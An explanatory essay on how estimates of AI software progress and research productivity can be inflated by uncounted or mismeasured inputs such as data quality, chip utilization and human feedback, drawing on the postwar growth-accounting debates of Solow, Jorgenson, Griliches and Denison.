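# Uncounted and mismeasured inputs in estimates of AI research productivity

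## What accounts of AI progress count and what they leave over

Accounts of AI progress usually split the improvement in models into a part that comes from computation and a part that comes from everything else. A developer trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments. Capability has grown faster than the extra computation can explain, and these accounts usually credit the difference to better algorithms or more productive research.

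That difference is only what remains after counting training computation, though. When a model does more with the same computation, the researchers may have become more productive, or the developer may have used more of something nobody counted, such as cleaner text, chips that sit idle less, more engineers, or more paid human judgement. Someone who sees only the computation and the test scores can't tell these cases apart. The distinction matters because a better method can be reused at almost no cost, while a paid input must keep growing to sustain growth.

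### Measuring progress in units of compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often don't publish it, so outsiders commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, and most of the literature does the same.

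Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whatever causes the fall. Many papers call it algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, who has co-written several of them, concluded in a 2026 newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI that this name is "probably a bit of a misnomer", since better data also lowers the requirement. Every change in method or data has a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have had to grow to produce the same improvement. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all the gains accumulated since some base year.

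Suppose a laboratory reached some test score last year with 10²⁴ operations. This year it changes its recipe and reaches the same score with a quarter of that. The change has a compute-equivalent gain of four, and software progress for the year is 4×. The laboratory also has a bigger budget, and its new flagship model uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Matching the flagship with last year's recipe would have taken 16 × 10²⁴ operations. Effective compute has therefore grown sixteenfold, with a factor of four from the extra operations and another four from the new recipe.

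### Two subtractions

Economists have a word for what such a subtraction leaves. The residual is the growth in output left over after one takes away the contributions of all counted inputs. It is also the growth rate of total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all counted inputs combined, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance. In AI one can subtract twice, which gives two different residuals:

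- software progress = growth of capability, expressed in units of compute, minus growth of training compute
- growth of research productivity = software progress minus growth of research effort

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so that factors which multiply become terms which add.

Suppose the laboratory in the example tripled its research effort (its staff and the computing it uses for experiments) over the year. Software efficiency rose fourfold and effort threefold, so research productivity rose by a third. Now suppose the models and their scores are the same, but a factor of two of the recipe's fourfold gain came from text that the laboratory paid contractors to clean. Then three times the effort produced only a twofold gain, and research productivity fell by a third.

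Nearly all published rates are rates of software progress. Estimates that also account for growth in research effort, the second subtraction in the definition above, mostly come from the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. They divide by that growth instead of subtracting it, because the debate concerns how many doublings of efficiency one doubling of research effort produces. Cunningham and colleagues compare a yearly tripling of efficiency with a yearly tripling of effort and get a ratio of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year (a factor of about 2.5) by growth of 0.86 in the staff of leading laboratories (about 2.4) and gets a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Subtracting instead would leave a residual close to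 zero in both calculations.

Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a spending-weighted average of the growth in human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Their model treats data separately, as a direct input to capability, but they found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it and left it out of the numerical exercise. Spending on data should be subtracted at either the first or the second subtraction, depending on how it is classified. At present it is subtracted at neither, which inflates the residual by an amount that depends on how much data matters and how fast the spending grows.

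### How the 2024 estimate worked

The first measurements came from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, now took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. This estimate depends heavily on the chosen performance target. An old model can reach an easy target with extra compute alone, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but it might never reach a hard one, in which case all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI researchers put the resulting spread at about a factor of ten. Instead of choosing a target, they fitted a curve to a hundred vision models and estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

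Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the statistical method over to text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an empirical formula that links a model's error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the remaining letters are constants to estimate. The formula has no place for better methods, so the researchers made one. They replaced N and D by "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

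N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the fit treats the newer model as if it were larger and trained on more text. The fit estimates the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, α′ and β′. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, their sum is the growth rate of effective compute.

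The team gathered over 400 language models with scores on three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They took most of the information from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. About 231 models had the test score, publication date, parameter count and dataset size that the formula requires. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed roughly 50 more. The team then compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data, and accounts for about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores.

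In the preferred version, the compute required for a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000×, though the team notes that it never observed a gain that large between any two models in the data. Physical compute grew roughly a million times over the same period. The team also estimates that the transformer, the 2017 network design on which nearly all current language models are based, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), or almost two years of progress at the average rate.

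The fitted formula has no term for algorithms, though, and distinguishes better training recipes from worse ones only by date. Whatever made later models better at equal N and equal D goes into α′ and β′, including anything a developer paid for. Ho and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a gain came from an algorithm that learns more from the same text or from better text, so their figure covers both. In growth accounting terms, data is a mismeasured input here because the formula counts its quantity but not its quality. The figure also covers only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, and excludes any later training.

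### Later estimates

Language-model test sets from the 2010s are of little use for measuring current systems, and models tend to reach near-maximum scores on newer benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It models capability as k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within the same family (three generations of Meta's LLaMA), assuming that they share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

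A "recipe" here means algorithms and data together, and b does not separate them. The estimate excludes distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, because the larger model's compute would otherwise go uncounted. The weakest part of the estimate is k, since using only the LLaMA 2 family gives 4× a year and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×.

Aaron Scher (2025) used a simpler method, picking a capability level, listing the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measuring how fast the required compute fell. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) fitted a statistical model as part of a forecast of the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete. The table lists these estimates with the others, giving Scher's figures as Ho reports them in the Epoch AI newsletter.

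| Source | What the figure covers | Compute requirement falls each year by | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); 1.5× to 64× in a later recalculation on updated data |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 16× median; 20× as overall judgement | 2× to 200× (80%, for the judgement) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | about 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
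| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best recipe at each date | Mostly pre-training | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026), own guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
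| Tadepalli (2026), pool of earlier estimates | Half inference, half training | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) |

Every interval in the table includes 4×, so the estimates do not directly contradict one another, but the differences between them compound. Five years of software progress would cut the required compute by a factor of 243 at 3× a year and by a factor of 100,000 at 10×. Ho describes his 10× as a best guess that could change from day to day. The intervals are wide, and there are also doubts about the statistics behind several of the rows.

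Secondary sources report different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from larger investment and 3× from algorithms, then rounds the product of 11.25× down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The *Safety Report* lists data as a driver of progress separate from algorithms, but it defines efficiency as using less compute for the same performance, so a model that improves because its developer bought better text counts as more efficient.

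Newer estimates are scarce. Tadepalli's, the most recent in the table, pools older measurements. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware, which measures efficiency in use rather than in training. A sixth goes to a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who accounted for an efficiency gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli excludes the 2,700× that came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of compute and pools only the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 0.09 log points a year. Dropping that figure and scaling up the other weights would raise the pooled estimate to about 3×.

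Cunningham and colleagues report a series running into 2026 in which the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or roughly 2.5× a year. Unless the hardware stays fixed, some of that fall could come from faster or busier chips rather than from a reduction in the operations needed. For current frontier models, they consider estimates of training compute since 2024 too uncertain to give a firm rate.

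### Inputs missing from the accounts

At least five kinds of costly input have no entry of their own in these calculations.

- Data quality: the accounts count tokens, and a token of raw web text weighs as much as one from a carefully filtered collection.
- Hardware use: where parameter or token counts are missing, estimators work from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed share of peak speed, so a laboratory that runs its chips better than they assume looks like one with better algorithms.
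- Engineering: a rate of software progress takes no account of labour at all, and the headcounts that go into research productivity lump together the people who devise methods, the people who keep the machines running and everyone else on the payroll.
- Human feedback: the ratings and model answers that people write for post-training add almost nothing to the operation count, and because outside contractors supply many of them, they add little to the staff count either.
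- Evaluation tools: laboratories decide which changes to keep by means of test suites and automatic graders, whose cost no published estimate subtracts.

Some of these inputs are growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a report from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, that by February 2026 nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated, graded tasks on which a model practises. The same paper notes that GitHub, the code-hosting site, recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, over five times the figure a year earlier, and that selected code of this kind ends up in training data. Commits are a poor unit of measurement, since coding agents now produce many of them and most may be worthless for training. But people and machines may be putting in more total work for each comparable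 improvement even as improvements arrive faster. An account that includes only training compute and laboratory staff as inputs would show this as a rise in research productivity.

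## When an uncounted input inflates the residual

When an account leaves out an input, the error in its growth estimate depends on how strongly that input affects capability multiplied by how fast the input grows. Leaving out an input that never grows therefore causes no error, however important the input is.

### The size of the error

Suppose capability depends on training compute, C, and on one other costly input, X, such as hours of paid text cleaning:

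capability = A · C^k · X^m

The exponents k and m are elasticities. An input's elasticity is the percentage rise in output that follows from a 1% rise in that input. A stands for whatever lets a laboratory get more out of the same inputs. The k here is the one in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale corresponds to the logarithm of this formula. In logarithmic growth rates the formula turns into a sum, a decomposition that Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces to Robert Solow's work of the 1950s:

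growth of capability = k × growth of C + m × growth of X + growth of A

An estimator who doesn't know about X converts capability growth into units of compute, which means dividing by k, and then subtracts the growth of C. That leaves

measured residual = (growth of A) / k + (m / k) × growth of X

True productivity growth, in units of compute, is (growth of A) / k, and the rest of the residual is error. If m / k, the elasticity of X relative to compute, is 0.2, a laboratory gains about as much from 10% more X as from 2% more compute.

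A residual of 3× a year is close to the three figures that open *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which imply that compute requirements halve every six to eight months. If X also triples every year, both growth rates are 1.10 in logarithms. With a relative elasticity of 0.2, X accounts for 0.22 of the 1.10, and the remaining 0.88 corresponds to about 2.4× a year. With a relative elasticity of 0.5, X accounts for half, which leaves about 1.7×. Over five years, the corrected rates compound to factors of 81 and 16, instead of 243.

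| Yearly growth of the omitted input | Corrected residual if relative elasticity is 0.2 | Corrected residual if relative elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 2× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 3× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| 10× | 1.9× | 0.95× |

The bottom right cell is below 1, which would mean that the laboratory got slightly less out of its inputs each year even though its models improved quickly.

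The 3× figure can still be a correct estimate of how fast compute requirements fall, but it is a mistake to read it as the rate at which methods improve.

The formula requires the relative elasticity, and economists usually infer elasticities from prices. A firm that minimises its costs adjusts its spending until an extra dollar buys the same improvement whichever input it goes to. The ratio of two inputs' elasticities then equals the ratio of spending on them, so a relative elasticity of 0.2 describes a laboratory that spends 20 cents on X for every dollar of training compute. Hulten regards this dependence on prices as the trade-off for a method that needs so little data. The assumption that firms minimise costs this way is shaky for AI laboratories, whose budgets can multiply within a year and who often can't tell what a batch of data is worth until they have trained on it. Direct experiments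 would be better evidence, such as the one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which tested every year's public training recipe on every year's public text.

The formula also assumes that the contributions can be added together. Abramovitz (1993) argued in *The Search for the Sources of Growth* that this is the basic weakness of growth accounts, because the sources of growth affect one another. If clean text improves a large model more than a small one, some of the improvement depends on both the text and the compute, and there's no correct way to divide it between them. The corrected rates in the table are therefore approximations, and they are probably less accurate where the inputs have grown a lot.

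### Four kinds of error

The simplest case is an omitted input. When contractors write model answers for post-training and the account leaves out their work, the residual includes the growth of that work multiplied by its elasticity.

An account can also include an input but record the wrong quantity. Training compute is an example, since outsiders often have to guess at it. Compute has a weight of one in its own units, so if its recorded growth is too low by some factor, the residual is too high by the same factor. For an input with a smaller weight, the error in the residual's growth is the growth of the measurement error times the weight, as Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) showed for national accounts in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*. Anyone who corrects for a missing input can make the same kind of mistake by using spending where the formula requires a quantity. If a laboratory's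 bill for expert annotators triples while their hourly rate doubles, it has bought only 1.5 times as many hours. At a relative elasticity of 0.5, the correct adjustment reduces the residual from 3× to about 2.4×, whereas an adjustment based on the bill would reduce it to 1.7×.

Ignoring changes in an input's quality is a problem of units. A tonne of good coal gives more heat than a tonne of poor coal, so when a factory switches to the better coal, an account in tonnes understates the growth of fuel input, while an account in units of heat does not. Tokens of training text are like tonnes because they measure quantity but not quality, and text has no accepted equivalent of a unit of heat. Inferring a dataset's quality from how much better the model became would make the residual disappear by definition. Jorgenson and Griliches allowed an adjustment for quality only where it rested on fresh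 evidence, such as the relative prices of the different grades.

Finally, a laboratory may record an input under another product. The laboratory in the earlier example matched last year's score with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴. If a larger model had generated part of the training text using another 2.5 × 10²³ operations, the total compute required would have fallen by a factor of two, not four. It is unclear how much of the compute used to train the larger model should also be counted, because the laboratory may have built that model to sell and would have trained it anyway.

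There are many opportunities for this kind of error. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what else developers run before the run that produces a named model: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and training for models they never release. Of these, only the synthetic data is an ingredient of the final model, as purchased text is, while the experiments are research effort.

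### Constant errors and growing errors

An error that stays the same from year to year distorts levels but not growth. Some estimators work from chip counts and an assumed utilization, which is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful operations. If they assume 30% and the truth is 40% every year, all their compute figures are a quarter too low, but the growth between any two years is right. The error does distort comparisons between laboratories, because one whose compute they estimated this way will look a third more efficient than an identical one that published its true count.

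If utilization instead rises from 20% to 40% over three years, the same chips running for the same time perform twice as many operations by the end. An estimator who keeps the assumed utilization fixed misses that doubling, which comes to 1.26× a year. If the measured residual were 3× a year, true software progress would be only about 2.4× a year.

This error is limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. A laboratory at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and in practice much less. Past changes in utilization may also have been modest. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists rates for large runs between 2019 and 2025 that differ by less than a factor of two. Purchases of text or human judgement have no comparable limit, so they can push up the residual for as long as budgets keep growing.

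### When the residual is not inflated

In several situations, an uncounted or badly counted input does not change the residual or even makes it too small. If a laboratory spends the same on evaluation tools every year and gets the same amount of work out of them, that input does not grow, so it contributes nothing to output growth. The tools may be indispensable to the laboratory's success, but they would not explain why it has improved since last year.

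An uncounted input that moves with compute may not inflate the residual. Suppose that at any given date, models with more compute also tend to have better text. Someone who fits a curve to capability and compute will then overestimate the effect of compute, because the estimate includes the effect of the text. The residual will be unaffected or slightly too low. Training datasets have grown about 2.5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this growth in the amount of text does not need to be subtracted separately because the number of tokens is already a factor in the compute count.

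Gains from an uncounted input may be attributed to compute or left in the residual, depending on which models the estimator compares. Ho and colleagues compared models within one family. If those models share their training data, their differences reflect compute alone, and all of the improvement in training text from one generation to the next ends up in the residual. This design gives a better estimate of the effect of compute, but it doesn't keep uncounted inputs out of the residual.

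*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates shared progress from effects specific to each company, so an uncounted input can be misattributed in more ways. If every developer buys better text each year, the gain looks like shared progress. If one developer buys much more than the others, it looks like a company effect, and if spending on text rises with compute, it looks like scaling. In one of the paper's comparisons, the smallest model that scored roughly 17% on a benchmark shrank from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations, a factor of 50. Shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to that reduction, and either contribution could include purchased inputs.

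Compute may also inflate the time trend, even though every estimator counts it. The compute budgets of notable models have grown at a fairly steady 4.1× a year, so a trend over time is hard to tell apart from a trend over compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many measured efficiency gains may result from larger budgets rather than a stream of new inventions. They attribute 88% of the gain they extrapolated (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the switch from older LSTM networks to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

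The way an account assigns weights can also reduce the error from an omitted input. In national accounts, the weights of the inputs are shares of total cost and have to sum to 100%. Denison noted in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969) that he and his opponents both followed this rule. Leaving out an input with a 20% share therefore shifts its weight to the counted inputs. The error is then the missing share times the difference between the growth of the missing input and the average growth of the others.

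When an estimate of research productivity weights inputs by spending, leaving one out biases the residual only if that input grew at a different rate from the counted inputs. Suppose staff and experimental computing both tripled in a year, and the estimate omits human feedback, which makes up a fifth of the true cost. If feedback also tripled, total effort tripled and the residual is correct. If feedback grew tenfold, effort grew 3.8×, and the estimate overstates research productivity. If feedback grew only 1.5×, effort grew 2.6×, and the estimate understates research productivity. The same logic applies to Tadepalli's baseline, which puts all the weight on staff, so leaving out experimental computing overstates research productivity only if that computing grew faster than staff.

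An input that seems to be missing is sometimes already counted as part of another input. Hulten points out that national totals of labour and capital already include the scientists and laboratories that do research, so subtracting research spending again would count it twice. Similarly, a laboratory's headcount may already include the engineers who build its data pipelines.

The residual will be too small if the counted input grows more slowly than the estimator assumes. Suppose utilization falls from 40% to 30% in a year because a much larger cluster is harder to keep busy. An estimator who holds it constant will overstate compute growth by a third and understate software progress by the same factor. Similarly, if most of a company's new employees sell its products, total headcount overstates the growth of research effort. These errors offset those from uncounted inputs, and without figures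 for both, one can't say whether the published residuals are too large or too small overall.

### What counts as an input

All of this assumes that one can recognise an input. Jorgenson and Griliches quote a test from Abramovitz, who described productivity growth as the effect of "costless" advances in technology, management and organization. An input has a cost, which he defined as "the employment of scarce resources with alternative uses". He meant the test to cover more than machines and hours of work. In *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956), he had already argued that investment means any use of resources that raises future output, including research, education and health. Beyond these, he saw that people also gradually increase applied knowledge without making the costly choices that economists think of as input.

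The test is easiest to apply to a copied idea. Suppose a laboratory reads a competitor's paper, finds a better way to schedule the learning rate, and adopts it. This takes perhaps a few days of an engineer's time and deprives nobody of anything, since the competitor can still use the schedule. Apart from those days, the laboratory used no resources to get the gain, so the gain belongs in its productivity. The industry as a whole did use resources to develop the idea, but the competitor spent them once, and the amount doesn't grow as more laboratories copy the idea.

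A purchased dataset is an input. The laboratory pays contractors who could have done other work, or a licence fee it could have spent on chips, and it has to buy more data to get a further improvement of the same kind next year. But a dataset is also durable. If a laboratory buys one and trains three generations of models on it, the purchase raises its input once and can't explain any improvement between the first generation and the third.

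Inventing a data filter can take scarce resources, but the finished filter, like a copied idea, can be reused without being invented again. Suppose a team spends a year and a good deal of computing on a program that separates useful web pages from useless ones. The laboratory can then apply the same program to ten times as much text in later training runs. Some filters use a language model to score every page, so they need more computing as the amount of text grows. That computing is an input to training, while the year of work was an input to research.

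The test sorts gains by cost and does not identify their causes. A laboratory may buy more data because a new training method has made data more valuable. Hulten describes the same problem with machinery. In his example, output per worker grows at a steady rate, and a third of the growth is conventionally attributed to additional capital, although that capital would never have accumulated without technical change. Subtracting the data's contribution is still right for estimating what the laboratory could have achieved without paying for the data, but it is misleading for estimating how much progress would have happened without the new method.

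One objection is that research has a cost too. Researchers are scarce and well paid, and they could be doing other work. METR (2026), a report from an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated this cost for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 such improvements and cost about $170,000, and probably more, because the easy improvements tend to come first. If everything with a cost counts as an input, nearly all progress in algorithms comes from inputs, and hardly any is left to call productivity.

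The answer depends on which residual one means. Software progress concerns the inputs needed to train a model to a given capability. A training run uses chip time and the services of a dataset, but it doesn't use up the research behind its recipe, which is just as available for the next run. The cost of inventing the filter should therefore stay uncounted for this residual, while spending on text that a laboratory has to keep buying should be subtracted. Research productivity concerns the inputs needed to find improvements, and here the objection is correct. Wages, experimental computing and the year spent on the filter all have to be subtracted. Some residual can still remain because, as Hulten explains, research may benefit people who didn't pay for it. If the total benefit exceeds the return to those who paid, the difference shows up in the residual.

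An input's contribution should be deducted only once. In the earlier example, a laboratory's recipe improved fourfold while its research effort tripled, and paid text cleaning accounted for a factor of two. Removing that factor leaves software progress of 2×. If the threefold growth in effort already includes the people who cleaned the text, then dividing 2 by 3 deducts their work twice. This overstates the fall in research productivity, which was less than a third and may have been zero.

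## How postwar economists tried to shrink the residual

In the 1950s economists found that growth in labour and capital accounted for surprisingly little of the growth in national output. They argued for much of the next two decades about how much of the remainder was a real gain in productivity and how much was measurement error. Both sides published their calculations in detail, so we can see which corrections held up.

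### A large remainder

Solomon Fabricant reported the finding in 1954, and Moses Abramovitz, John Kendrick and Robert Solow reinforced it over the next three years (Griliches 1994, *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*). Abramovitz compared an index of American output with an index of inputs and concluded in 1956 that a very large part of the growth in total output, and most of the growth in output per head, came from getting more out of each unit of labour and capital as economists then measured them.

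Solow's paper of 1957 supplied the theory behind most later studies, including the decomposition of growth in the previous section. For labour and capital it gives

residual = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

The income shares serve as the elasticities, assuming that every input earns what its last unit adds to output. Suppose labour receives 70% of national income and capital 30%, and that labour grows by 1% a year and capital by 3%. The inputs then account for 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 percentage points of growth. If output grows by 3.5%, the residual is 1.9 points, more than half of the total. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to the residual.

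According to Hulten, the residual, which Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance", mixes things economists want to measure, such as better technology and organization, with things they don't, such as omitted inputs, measurement errors and a badly specified formula. Random errors might cancel out over time, but the error accumulates if a price index misses part of the improvement in machines every year.

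The people who found the residual were embarrassed by it, but many economists soon began to call it "technical change", a label of the same kind as "algorithmic progress". Griliches thought the new name had turned the residual, perhaps inadvertently, "from a gap in our understanding into an intellectual asset". In an earlier retrospective, *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* (1988), he admitted that he had found the large residuals uncomfortable even under that name.

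### From 1.60% to 0.10%

In 1967 Jorgenson and Griliches proposed that accurate accounts would leave almost no residual. They presented this as a hypothesis that data could refute and tested it on the U.S. private economy from 1945 to 1965.

They started with a conventional account, measuring labour by the number of people at work and capital by the stock of land, buildings, equipment and inventories. Output grew by 3.49% a year and these inputs by 1.83%, so inputs accounted for 52.4% of the growth and productivity rose by 1.60% a year. They then made five corrections, each on top of the previous ones.

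| Correction | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49% | 1.60% | 52.4% |
| Method of adding up | 3.39% | 1.49% | 54.3% |
| Prices of investment goods | 3.59% | 1.41% | 61.0% |
| Utilization of capital and labour | 3.59% | 0.96% | 71.6% |
| Weights of different capital goods | 3.59% | 0.58% | 82.7% |
| Schooling of workers | 3.59% | 0.10% | 96.7% |

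The conventional account added quantities at the prices of one fixed year. Jorgenson and Griliches instead averaged the growth rates of the components, weighting each by its current share of income or spending, but this made little difference to the residual.

Statisticians estimate the quantity of new buildings and machines by dividing what firms spend on them by a price index. For most buildings, the official index tracked the cost of materials and construction labour, not the price of the finished building. If builders learn to do more with the same materials and hours, such an index rises too fast and the recorded quantity of new buildings grows too slowly. The official construction index rose by 50% between 1947 and 1959, while an index based mainly on the prices of finished structures rose by 26%. Jorgenson and Griliches used the index that rose by 26%. For equipment, they used the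 consumer durables price index instead of the official one, because they thought it accounted better for improvements in quality.

These changes raise the growth of capital, which reduces the residual. But new buildings and machines are also part of output, so the same changes raise output growth, which increases the residual. When investment and the price error both grow at steady rates, the net effect on productivity growth is the growth of the price error multiplied by the difference between capital's share of input and investment's share of output. If those shares are 36% and 20%, a price index that rises 2 points a year too fast inflates productivity growth by 0.32 points. Correcting only the capital stock would put the error at 0.72 points. In the actual data, the corrected prices added 0.20 points to output growth, and productivity growth fell by only 0.08 points.

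A machine that runs two shifts a day does more work than an identical one that runs a single shift, but both count equally in a measure of the capital stock. To estimate how many hours machines ran, Jorgenson and Griliches used work by Murray Foss, who had compared the electricity used by motors in American factories with the motors' total horsepower. The data suggested that factories had come to run their motors for more hours per year. Jorgenson and Griliches assumed that all other capital, inside and outside manufacturing, had followed the same trend, which they called "a very strong assumption". They also replaced the number of workers with hours worked, adjusted for people working less intensively when their hours are long. Shorter working hours reduced their estimate of input growth, but longer machine hours increased it by more.

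The conventional account weighted each kind of capital by its purchase price, but its contribution to a year's production depends on what a year of its use is worth. Suppose a building and a set of machines each cost $1 million, and investors require a return of 10%. If the building loses 2% of its value in a year and the machines lose 15%, a year's use costs $120,000 for the building and $250,000 for the machines. (This ignores taxes and changes in asset prices, which the full formula includes.) Equipment should therefore get more weight than it would based on purchase price, and land should get less. Because the stock of equipment was growing quickly and the amount of land was not growing, weighting by annual cost raised the measured growth of total capital.

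Earlier estimates counted every hour of work the same, whoever did it. Jorgenson and Griliches divided male workers by years of schooling and weighted their hours by relative pay. In 1959, men with four years of college earned about three times as much as men with at most four years of elementary school. As the workforce became better educated, labour input per hour rose on this measure by between 0.6% and 1.2% a year in the periods they examined.

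After these adjustments, productivity grew by 0.10% a year. The two economists still held that knowledge had contributed to growth. They argued that people acquire it through costly investment, much as they acquire machines, so most of its effects show up as ordinary returns to inputs and not in the residual.

The last figure depends heavily on the starting year. Jorgenson and Griliches measured from 1945 to 1965 because both years were peaks in their productivity series. When they started from the 1953 peak instead, the same five corrections reduced productivity growth from 2.12% to 0.72% a year, and inputs explained 79.2% of the growth in output. The residual was much smaller but not negligible. They said the weakest part of their study was using long-term trends to adjust for utilization, when actual use of labour and capital varied from year to year.

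### Denison's reply

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution estimated that productivity contributed 1.37 percentage points a year to American growth between 1950 and 1962. The series by Jorgenson and Griliches gave 0.30 for the same years. In 1969 the US government's Office of Business Economics, which was considering publishing its own input measures, printed Denison's attempt to explain the difference.

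Differences in definition explained little of the gap between Denison's estimate and that of Jorgenson and Griliches. Denison measured output after depreciation for the whole economy, while Jorgenson and Griliches measured output before depreciation for the private economy, but by chance these differences almost cancelled. A like-for-like version of Denison's estimate came to 1.38, which left a gap of 1.08 points. The utilization adjustment for capital accounted for 0.58 points, and no other item that Denison identified accounted for more than 0.12. The remainder included 0.33 points that he could not separate by cause and calculated as a residual.

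Denison's simplest objection to the utilization adjustment was that it covered too much. By his weights, factory equipment that ran on electric motors made up at most 1.4% of total input. If its use increased by 1.16% a year, the rate he preferred as a long-run trend, this would add about 0.016 points to the growth of total input. Jorgenson and Griliches had used a rate of 1.60% for these years and applied it to all capital and land, which had a weight of 36.2% in their account, so their adjustment added 0.58 points. Their method implied that Americans were using houses, office furniture, railway stations and farmland more intensively every year, at the same rate as factory motors.

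He also doubted the rate itself. For the years up to 1954, it came from a comparison with 1939, when the economy was still depressed and many machines stood idle, so part of the measured increase was recovery from the Depression.

A subtler objection was that measured capital already included some of the increase in machine hours. Firms can pay more for machines that break down less often and so run for more hours. The higher price raises the measured capital stock, so an adjustment for hours counts the improvement twice. Shifts of equipment between industries can also raise average machine hours without changing what the equipment contributes to output. Denison imagined two industries with $1 million of equipment each, one running it for 120 hours a week and the other for 40. If both earn a return of 10%, their equipment contributes equally to output. If half a million dollars of equipment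 then moves from the second industry to the first, average machine hours rise by 25%, but the equipment still earns $200,000 in total and contributes as much as before.

Denison accepted that machine hours sometimes rise because managers learn to use equipment more continuously. He wanted to classify this as an advance in knowledge, since it came from a better way of working and not from more investment. Jorgenson and Griliches classified it under capital. Anyone who accounts for AI progress has to make the same choice when engineers find a way to keep chips busier. The gain falls under compute if they count the operations performed, but stays in the residual if they count the chips.

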